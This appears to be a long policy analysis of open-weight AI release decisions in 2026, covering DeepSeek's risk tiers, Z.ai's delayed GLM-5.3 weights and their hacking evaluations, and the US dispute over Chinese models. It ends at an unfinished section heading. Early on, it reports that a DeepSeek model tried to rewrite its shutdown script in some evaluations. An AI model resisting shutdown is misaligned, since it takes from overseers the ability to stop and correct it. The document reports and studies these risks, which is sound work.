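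TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek assesses published weights separately from its website and API, so a model may pass for one and fail for the other. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that every model intended for open release must be tested in all four areas without the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own service.

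Concordia AI evaluated a DeepSeek model in November, at DeepSeek's request. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of tests with the filters on and 40% with them off.

### One model, four verdicts

Suppose DeepSeek builds a new model and scores its dangerous ability in each area out of 100, with the service filters off. All the figures are invented.

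| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Closed frontier | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 85 | 72 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological threats | 55 | 70 | 48 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 65 | 66 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 35 | L1 |

The new model averages 55, slightly above the strongest open-weight model (51) and far below the closed frontier (70). An overall ranking would put it in L2. But DeepSeek judges each area separately, and the model's skill at manipulation puts it in L3 for that area, so DeepSeek cannot publish the weights without a documented margin.

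For example, DeepSeek's experts might place the red line for manipulation at 80 and think that outsiders who improve the model could raise its score by ten points, to 76. DeepSeek would then have to decide whether a four-point margin is enough. If it decides so, the ethics committee must still approve the release, and the L2 conditions for cyberattacks also apply. If not, DeepSeek could offer the model only through its own service, where the filters stay on, or train it further and test it again.

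The verdict could also change even if the model stayed the same. If another company published an open-weight model that scored 75 on cyberattacks, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 in that area. Such shifts can add up over many releases, but DeepSeek's assessors have a chance to notice the trend because they must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one.

### What DeepSeek decides for itself

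The policy contains no numbers like those in the example. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. The red lines draw on categories from a framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, but DeepSeek judges how close a model is to them and how much distance is enough, so a sceptical outsider could not check the four points.

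DeepSeek's own employees approve its releases. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts when it sees a need. DeepSeek has separated the teams that evaluate models from those that release them. This should protect the evaluators from some pressure, but managers and product staff still sit on the committee that hears their results.

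The testing rule also leaves a gap. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI also tested the model after training away its refusals and fine-tuning it for dangerous tasks. DeepSeek's policy allows such tests, but the published accounts describe only tests without service filters.

Even so, DeepSeek has now stated in advance which results would make it withhold weights and promised to explain each release in the model card. Outsiders can at least ask which tier a model was in and compare the answer with their own tests. Few other developers of open-weight models have committed to as much.

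DeepSeek may have written the policy in response to its models' growing ability, Concordia AI's findings or the prospect of regulation. The last is plausible because the policy's tiers resemble those that scholars had proposed for the state. Liu doubts that any company will keep to its own rules when safety and commercial interest conflict, and the policy was still untested by such a conflict when DeepSeek published it. A hard test would be a model that could hack as well as the best closed models, if customers and Chinese chip makers were eager to have it and DeepSeek's own experts disagreed about its safety margin.

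## What happened when Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, nearly four months before DeepSeek published its rules. Z.ai said the model had become so good at hacking that the company would hold back the weights for about two weeks. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the company wanted to complete its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before. Concordia AI wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner was commenting on his organisation's partner.

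### A better hacker than Z.ai had planned

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all its improvement came from later training. Z.ai writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that during this training "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai was surprised by how much better the model also became at writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to attack.

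Z.ai's own scores show the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. CyberGym tests whether a model can find and confirm known flaws, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can exploit them.

| Test (higher means more capable) | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
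| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours (of 869) | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |

GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the best closed models at finding flaws, but Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, scored less than five points below it. GLM-5.3 was much worse than the closed models at exploiting flaws, but far better than Kimi K3. The marginal risk of publishing GLM-5.3 therefore came mostly from its ability to write exploits.

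### The two weeks

Z.ai first gave the model to selected partners, who tested it in controlled settings. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (Zhipu is Z.ai's Chinese name) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies among them. The partners confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. According to news.baeke.info (2026), the flaws had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years on average. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them at launch and was keeping the other 2,383 confidential, as security researchers normally do until the software's makers have had time to fix them. The partners must have started work before the model was announced, because Z.ai reported these findings the same day.

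Z.ai also offered help to defenders outside this group. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* reports that the company launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. Z.ai also promised to audit selected open-source projects. In a post quoted by Axios, it wrote that an open world "cannot have only open attack surfaces" and must also have open defenses.

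Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 but delayed other uses of the model only briefly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before the weights came out, lists subscriptions from $18 a month and a paid API. Z.ai had also been offering a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, anonymously on OpenRouter, where it quickly became popular. *GLM-5.3* (2026), by the German technology site KIberblick, dates the release of Flash's weights to 27 August. Z.ai released the full model's weights on 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement.

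Little is known about what Z.ai changed in the model during the delay. At launch, it described systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to make the model refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect only a hosted service. The *GLM-5.3* card explains the benchmarks at length but reports no safety tests, partner findings or changes made during the delay. Its hacking scores are the same as those Z.ai announced on 14 August. Either Z.ai did not repeat the tests, or its work on safeguards left the model just as capable of hacking, though perhaps less willing to do it. KIberblick concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

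Z.ai also tightened the licence. It had published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT License. Under the GLM-5.3 licence, a company that hosts the model for others must first pass a security review if it and its affiliates together have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how it works. A revenue threshold is a strange way to prevent misuse, because it applies to the largest cloud companies, which have their own security teams, and exempts a small host that never checks its customers. But it does give Z.ai a say in whether the companies that could take the most business from its own API can host the model.

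### What outsiders measured

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. CAISI measured an ExploitBench score of about 9.8 out of 16, counting the best of three tries at each task. Z.ai's own result is equivalent to about 8.7, so the company had not exaggerated the model's performance.

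Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's assessment on 29 September. In it, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and had given it only to vetted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. According to Le Fil IA (2026), a French site that publishes machine-written summaries of news reports, Anthropic found that the smaller Flash model built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 in API fees. Z.ai's safeguards failed in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

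Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so a reader could reasonably discount its report's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude models, whose safeguards withstood the same tests. But the finding about GLM-5.3's ability doesn't depend on Anthropic, because CAISI had ranked the model first among open-weight models twelve days earlier. Le Fil IA adds that CAISI's own tests support Anthropic's conclusions.

Japan's AI Safety Institute provided further confirmation on 30 October, after nearly getting the opposite result. It used ExploitBench's 41 tasks, which involve known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model submits an exploit, the grading software runs it, and the score depends on how much control the exploit achieves. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 at first averaged only 0.61 points out of 16, less than GLM-5.2. When the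 institute examined the logs, it found that in 32 of the tasks the model had never submitted anything for grading. It then changed how its software handled the model's earlier reasoning and ran the test again:

| Model | Average score (out of 16) | Tasks that reached the highest level | Tasks that reached the top three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
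| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

If a developer had stopped after the first run, it could have published the weights, honestly believing that the model was almost harmless. The institute warns that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not show that a model lacks it, particularly when users of open weights can freely change those conditions.

The result also made an earlier reassurance out of date. In July, US and UK government testers had found that Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, on any of the same 41 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited this as a sign that the alarm about open models might be greater than the threat. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the tasks.

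This does not mean that the model can break into any computer, because the institute ran V8 without the other protections of a real browser, and the model may have seen the flaws, or published exploits for them, during training. Irregular, a security research firm, tested something closer to a complete attack, in which a model has to plan an intrusion into a simulated network and recover from its mistakes. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once and never completed the other ten. This was still Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model.

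Irregular also found a reason to treat flaw-finding scores with caution. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had used code remembered from training, as Irregular had seen closed models do. CyberGym uses known flaws, so memory may also have raised the scores of GLM-5.3 and its rivals there. Memory can't explain the previously unknown flaws that Z.ai's partners confirmed.

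### Did attacks follow?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the launch on 17 August by warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". On 6 October Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, answered such fears by pointing out that there was little public evidence of serious attacks since the weights came out. His reply was fair, because people who predict harm should eventually be able to point to some, and by then anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for 39 days.

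But 39 days is a short time to notice attacks, let alone trace them to a model. Intruders try to stay hidden, and victims who find them may not disclose it. Even a victim with good records can usually see what the attacker did but not which model helped. Hugging Face, for example, did not know that OpenAI's models were responsible when it disclosed the July intrusion.

Misuse is harder to detect with open weights because no provider monitors how the model is used. The newsletter post *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites Anthropic's reports on criminals and spies who used Claude to automate their attacks. Anthropic could write those reports because the attackers used its service. If they had run GLM-5.3 themselves, Z.ai would have had no record of the attacks to report.

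KIberblick argues that attackers gain less from the release than the headlines suggest. Even the most compressed version of the full model is 217 gigabytes, and someone who can afford the hardware to run it could have paid $20 for a commercial model instead. This is a good argument about cost, but as KIberblick acknowledges, a commercial provider can refuse requests and close accounts. Attackers also don't have to buy the hardware. The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers running open-weight models on hijacked cloud machines.

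Official reports of AI-assisted attacks increased later in the autumn. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3, but the agency did not single out that model, and several others were available. Security researchers had worried about GLM-5.2 since June, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Attackers had also used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

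The type of attack is another reason to doubt GLM-5.3's role. The UK agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. GLM-5.3's main advance over earlier open models was its ability to write difficult exploits, which attackers using familiar methods don't need. It may still have contributed by doing routine work cheaply, but other models can do that too.

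So the public record doesn't show that the release caused serious harm, but it is only weak evidence that it didn't. Better evidence could come from investigators finding copies of the model on seized servers, or from a rise in attacks that required exploits earlier open models couldn't develop.

How publishing the weights benefits defenders is just as poorly documented. Z.ai's partners found the 2,436 flaws while the company still controlled the model. Their work is good evidence for giving defenders early access, but it doesn't show what defenders gained once everyone else had the weights too. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face in July, and a security team could use GLM-5.3 in the same way, without a provider blocking its requests, but nobody has published a comparable case for GLM-5.3.

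### The four conditions

Z.ai did not publish a criterion for delaying the weights before it tested GLM-5.3. It wrote that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected, but did not say how much ability would be too much. A staged release fits the yellow zone of the framework Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI. However, the framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example, so they must have finished at least that part after the decision. The framework also has no numerical thresholds for open weights.

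The company did better on testing. It measured how well the model could write exploits and published the results, including unflattering comparisons with closed models, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Most developers of open-weight models have published much less. But Z.ai has not reported testing how much better at hacking an attacker could make GLM-5.3 with further training. This was an obvious question, because Z.ai had itself more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score by training the same base model further. An outsider with less money might not achieve as much, but a safety margin would have to allow for some improvement.

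It is hard to see what result would have stopped the release. Z.ai deserves some credit for delaying after a worrying finding, since it could have published at once, as it had with earlier models. But it announced the release date along with the delay, named no result that would extend the delay, and published on that date. The finding that caused the delay still stood when the delay ended. If the danger was that the model could write exploits, two weeks of work on its refusals could not remove that danger. NIST (2026), the agency that includes CAISI, had given the same warning about GLM-5.2 in July. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it would lose control of how people modified the model.

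Outsiders could test the model's ability only after the release. CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and the Japanese institute all did, and they broadly confirmed what Z.ai had reported. They could not check the safety evaluation on which the release supposedly depended, because Z.ai has not published it. Even if CAISI had received the model on 14 August, its report would have come six days too late to influence the decision, assuming the work took as long as it did after the release.

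### A condition, preparation time or publicity?

Z.ai presented the delay as time to assess the model and make it safer, which implies that the release depended on the outcome. Little supports this implication, because there was no threshold or published result. The strongest evidence for it would be a record of what the partners reported and who could have postponed the release again.

Publicity is easier to document, because Z.ai announced the danger together with a benchmark on which it had narrowly beaten Anthropic's restricted model, and news reports repeated the comparison. The company also lost little by waiting. Two weeks is a normal gap between the launch of a Chinese developer's paid service and the release of its weights, and Moonshot had waited about as long with Kimi K3 without citing safety. In the meantime, Z.ai could sell access without competition from other hosts. A company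 with purely commercial motives might have chosen the same date.

Z.ai arranged early access for partners, free scanning for open-source projects and confidential reports of software flaws to software makers. It would have had less reason to do this if it had not wanted defenders to prepare, although the work was also good publicity. The delay is therefore best described as giving defenders time to prepare, whatever Z.ai's main motive was.

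Two weeks was very little time to prepare, however. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for more than four months before the weights of a comparable model became public. Software makers usually get about 90 days to repair a flaw before the people who found it publish the details, and users then have to install the update. On 14 August, Z.ai was keeping nearly 98% of its partners' findings confidential. Confidentiality protects users only while attackers cannot find the same flaws, and from 28 August attackers could search for them with the model that had found them. The usefulness of the delay depends largely on how many of the flaws had been repaired by 28 August. Z.ai could publish that number without helping attackers.

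## Are the safety arguments of closed developers commercial too?

A company that sells access to a closed model loses business when a rival gives away a similar one. If it warns that open weights are dangerous, it may be right, but the warning also protects its income. Suspicion of this commercial motive dominated a public dispute in the summer of 2026 over whether the United States should restrict Chinese models.

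### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025, officials had considered several measures, including a trade blacklist and a rule making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared regulation would stifle innovation had blocked all these measures, but some of those colleagues had since left. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, adds that officials discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers.

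These measures targeted Chinese models, most of which happen to be open-weight. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open weights as such.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House "AI czar" who still advised the administration, wrote on 19 July that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies, which the source did not name, proposed a ban on open models to the administration every three to five months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he had not taken part in any talks with the administration about banning Chinese open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

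Microsoft coordinated the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which 25 companies and organisations published on 24 July. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose a ban and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed that weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Anthropic was not among them.

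Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are rarely legitimate American businesses. He asked for three other measures:

- tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China;
- action against large-scale distillation (training a model on another's outputs);
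- mandatory safety testing, before release, of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The New York Times reported that the administration changed course after the outcry in Silicon Valley and concentrated on making American models more competitive.

### What the signatories sell

Most of the first 25 signatories had something to gain from free models. This table sorts them by main business, though several would fit in more than one row.

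| Main business | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Chips, computers, cloud services and hosting | Nvidia, Dell, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Telnyx |
| AI models, at least some with open weights | Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Reflection |
| Software and services that use models | Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow |
| Investing in start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
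| Other | American Innovators Network, Arena, Linux Foundation, Mariana Minerals, Mozilla |

Companies in the first row sell what people need to run a model, and those in the third pay for models or adapt them. Investors own shares in both kinds of company. The letter's requests also suit its signatories. They ask the government to give start-ups more access to computing power and defend distillation as a legitimate technique, but do not mention the chip export controls that cost Nvidia sales. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi accuses the signatories of wanting other companies' products to become cheap while keeping their own proprietary.

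But this is only weak support for the commercial explanation, because nearly every technology company buys, hosts or adapts models, so almost any list of signatories would look similar. Companies that sell access to closed models are a harder test. On 24 July, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Anthropic did not sign, as the commercial explanation would predict. Three days later, three of the four had signed, although none of them had changed its business.

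Google and OpenAI had other interests too. Google rents out computing power and publishes smaller models, and OpenAI had released gpt-oss. Public pressure probably also mattered. Above all, signing the letter committed them to very little. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson said that Chinese advances were not an argument against openness, but called for a national framework to evaluate models and manage their risks. The letter does not oppose testing, so OpenAI could sign it without giving up that position.

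Amazon is another awkward case because it signed the open-weights letter even though it is Anthropic's largest investor, as State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) points out. Amazon's cloud business explains the signature well enough, but its stake in Anthropic would have explained not signing equally well, so its interests did not really predict what it would do.

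Publishing weights can also hold back competitors, so a company's support for open weights doesn't show that it wants more competition. In October 2022 Sam Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that the company release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He argued in an email, which became public in a lawsuit and is reproduced in Willison (2026), that the release would deter others from publishing equally capable models and make it harder for newcomers to raise money.

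### Which of Anthropic's proposals would pay?

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Amodei says he supports chip controls because an authoritarian government might otherwise build stronger AI than the United States has, but the controls would also help his company, Anthropic. They make it harder for Chinese competitors to train and serve models, and may leave more chips for American buyers. They cost Anthropic little, while Nvidia loses customers.

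Action on distillation would help Anthropic even more directly. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* observes that no other company in the dispute could point to such direct commercial harm. But a broad rule against learning from other people's material could also hurt Anthropic, which had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. The signatories of the letter also accept that the law should deal with unlawful extraction from closed models, so the two sides disagree less about distillation than their public statements suggest.

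Mandatory testing would have mixed effects on Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) set out the details in June in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a developer would have to:

- test its models for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up these dangers;
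- publish a report on these risks at least every six months;
- let an independent evaluator see the unredacted report and publish criticism of it;
- answer to a government agency that could seek fines or stop it from deploying further models.

Anthropic would be among the first companies to bear these costs. Under the framework, complying with federal rules would also not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law, an odd request from a company that only wants to protect itself. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

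But Anthropic would also gain an advantage over developers of open weights. Under one of the framework's options, the agency could act if a model "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. A closed developer can count its filters and account bans as safeguards, while a developer that publishes weights cannot. The agency could therefore let one company sell access to its model while stopping another from publishing an equally capable one. The difference in control is real and may justify the difference in treatment, but that treatment would still be worth a lot of money to Anthropic.

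Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) had already called for outside testing, which is evidence against the idea that the company invented the proposal to deal with Kimi K3. But Anthropic was a closed developer then too, so the earlier call shows that its position is consistent, not that it is disinterested. Amodei's opposition to a ban is better evidence of disinterest, since he admits that a ban would have protected American AI companies from competition. Even so, he stated his opposition most clearly when much of the industry was accusing him of wanting a ban, and by then supporting one would have been damaging.

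### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest companies, bends regulation to serve its own interests. Sacks accused Anthropic of this well before the letter. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes an October 2025 post in which he called the company's strategy "sophisticated". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (MRC Free Speech America, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Sacks had conceded that Anthropic's motive might be ideological.

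Sacks also has business interests. His firm, Craft Ventures, invests in technology start-ups. He and the firm said they had sold large parts of their AI holdings, but Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic* notes that questions about his position continued. Another critic, Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model start-up 01.AI, wrote that the companies that had not signed were more interesting than those that had.

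The charge combines a claim about what Anthropic wants with a claim about what its rules would do. Only the second matters to a legislator, and anyone can examine it by reading the proposal. In August Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to write rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. The thresholds support the part of his answer about smaller companies.

They help a challenger less once it is large enough to be covered. Suppose a full set of tests and reports costs $20 million a year, an invented figure. That is 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but 4% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million. Anthropic also already has safety staff, while the challenger would have to hire them. So the rules could weaken competition somewhat even if everyone involved had good intentions.

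### A warning from OpenAI and a report from Congress

The same question applies to OpenAI. In August, Brockman warned in *The Defender’s Window* that the next Chinese open-weight release would probably make the threat from hackers much worse. In the same post, he urges security teams to adopt AI tools and recommends OpenAI's own, though he adds that competitors have plenty and that the choice of tool matters less than acting quickly. He also admits that OpenAI had underestimated how well its own models could hack. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* notes that the company had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks weeks earlier.

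Government testers in the United States and Japan later confirmed Brockman's claim that the model, GLM-5.3, was unusually good at writing attacks. His prediction about the effect on real attacks remains unproved.

The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published their own warning on 20 November. They had spent seven months investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report compares Chinese models to Huawei equipment. Small carriers kept buying Huawei's cheap equipment after Congress received a warning about the company in 2012, and replacing it later required a $5 billion programme. The chairmen fear that Chinese models will be harder to remove, because companies adapt and rename them and build them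 into other products.

The chairmen don't sell AI, although appearing tough on China has political benefits. Their recommendations also differ from what a closed developer would want. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but also an initiative to build American open-weight models, which would compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

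The two recommendations address different dangers. A ban might protect an American power company from hidden faults in a Chinese model, or from depending on a supplier in a hostile country. But the report warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights for a few thousand dollars, which would be just as true of an American model. It describes, as an early warning, break-ins at several large South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Barring Chinese models from American power companies would not prevent attacks like these.

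### How much should a motive count?

A commercial motive does not make an argument wrong, and anyone can check the reasoning without trusting the speaker. Published weights cannot be recalled, even if the person saying so profits from closed models. Similarly, Nvidia's profits do not change the fact that open weights let a hospital keep its data in-house.

Trust matters when someone reports a fact that others cannot check. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a certain model is dangerous. If someone then reports on the model, the new probability of danger is

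0.2 × *a* ÷ (0.2 × *a* + 0.8 × *b*),

where *a* is the chance that this speaker would make the report if the model were dangerous, and *b* the chance of the same report if it were safe. An interested speaker is likely to say the convenient thing in either case, so *a* and *b* are closer together and the report reveals less. The figures here are invented.

| Speaker | Report | *a* | *b* | New probability of danger |
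|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator | "Dangerous" | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Closed rival | "Dangerous" | 95% | 60% | 28% |
| Developer that wants to publish | "Safe" | 60% | 95% | 14% |
| Developer that wants to publish | "Dangerous" | 40% | 5% | 67% |

The rival's warning and the developer's reassurance should each shift opinion a little. An admission against the speaker's interest is almost as strong evidence as an independent test. Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 had become better at hacking than the company expected looks like such an admission, but a company may also call a fairly harmless model dangerous to make it seem powerful, which raises *b*.

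The same skepticism applies to both sides of the July dispute. Anthropic's statement that it has never advocated a ban covers both public and private conversations, but outsiders can check only the public ones. The anonymous claim that laboratories keep proposing bans is no easier to verify. When a closed developer says its unreleased model is too dangerous to publish, only that developer has the evidence unless it lets others test the model. Meta's assurance in October that Muse Spark Open had met its thresholds was equally hard to assess without the promised report. Some of the evidence behind the House report is in a classified annex.

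Publishing a model's weights makes claims about it easier to check, as the government tests of GLM-5.3 showed. Outsiders can check a closed developer's claims about its own models only to the extent that the developer gives them access.

### Independent testing before release

If an independent evaluator tested models before release, the public would not have to rely on a developer's reassurance or a rival's warning. Amodei wants tests to settle whether open models pose a greater risk, rather than have the question "decided in advance". Altman told reporters that he was open to mandatory testing, but said the "right version matters a lot".

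According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework that the White House drew up in August was voluntary, covered only closed models and provided for a 30-day government review before release. It did not define which models counted as state-of-the-art or as national security risks, and the White House did not plan to publish it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that customers would not know which tests officials had run or what counted as a pass. Customers also could not tell whether officials had set the pass mark before seeing the results.

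The scheme examined closed developers' models and exempted those of their open competitors, which is evidence against the idea that closed developers had captured the administration. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Later in August, Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* reported plans to include open-weight models in the scheme once they could hack as well as Mythos.

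Sacks's main objection to mandatory testing is delay. He predicts that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that license drivers, would create long queues. Kahn replies that restaurants and car makers still compete under safety rules. That supports regulation in general but doesn't show how long an AI test would take. A thirty-day test would add little delay to many American open releases, which already tend to come a hundred days or more after the paid service. It would be harder on a company that releases a new version every month, unless the agency tested only substantially more capable models.

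It is harder to settle which developers the rules should cover. Under Anthropic's June thresholds, a company could train a dangerous model, publish the weights and avoid every obligation because it earned and spent too little. The exemption for small developers weakens the charge of regulatory capture, but it also leaves this gap in safety. Anthropic suggests in its framework that a threshold based on models' abilities may eventually make sense. But regulators would then have to examine some small developers' models to find out whether the rules applied, and those developers could no longer be sure of their exemption. thezvi writes that critics of the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress that July, similarly feared that a regulator could later lower its thresholds. He answers that no law can guarantee that every open model will be allowed and also prevent catastrophes.

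Capture could also happen through the evaluators. If developers choose and pay their own, they may look for lenient ones, which Anthropic's framework calls "evaluator shopping". The framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that the industry pay them from a common fund. It also suggests limiting the agency's power by letting it act only on specific violations and only through the courts. These ideas are sensible, but the framework offers most of them as options. The largest companies are also doing much of the drafting. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller laboratories objected to the secrecy of the White House scheme, which officials had discussed with invited companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal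 gave much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how anyone would measure danger.

Anthropic's framework also fits open weights poorly in that it requires regular outside reviews but does not tie them to each release. If a review finds a problem in a closed model, the agency can ask a court to restrict access. With open weights, the evaluator would have to finish the review before publication.

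The largest gap is developers abroad. A voluntary American scheme does not bind Chinese companies, and Sacks argues that a compulsory one would handicap only American ones. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every model, foreign or American, to pass safety tests before it can be sold in the United States. Amodei goes further and says that testing must be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten it too.

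Outsiders can examine a foreign model before its weights are public, as American and British government testers did with Kimi K3. They published their assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July, a week after Moonshot opened its paid service and four days before it released the weights. A week is too short for thorough tests, and testers with only paid access cannot modify the model as an attacker would. The American and British findings also had no legal force.

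Making access to the American market depend on such findings would give them some force, but only over developers that need American customers. Moonshot wants a share of what large companies earn from hosting K3, so it would lose money if K3 failed the test and American hosts had to drop it. A developer with no American revenue could ignore the test and publish its weights, which an attacker in the United States could still download from a foreign site.

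## Does holding weights back help if another developer will publish?

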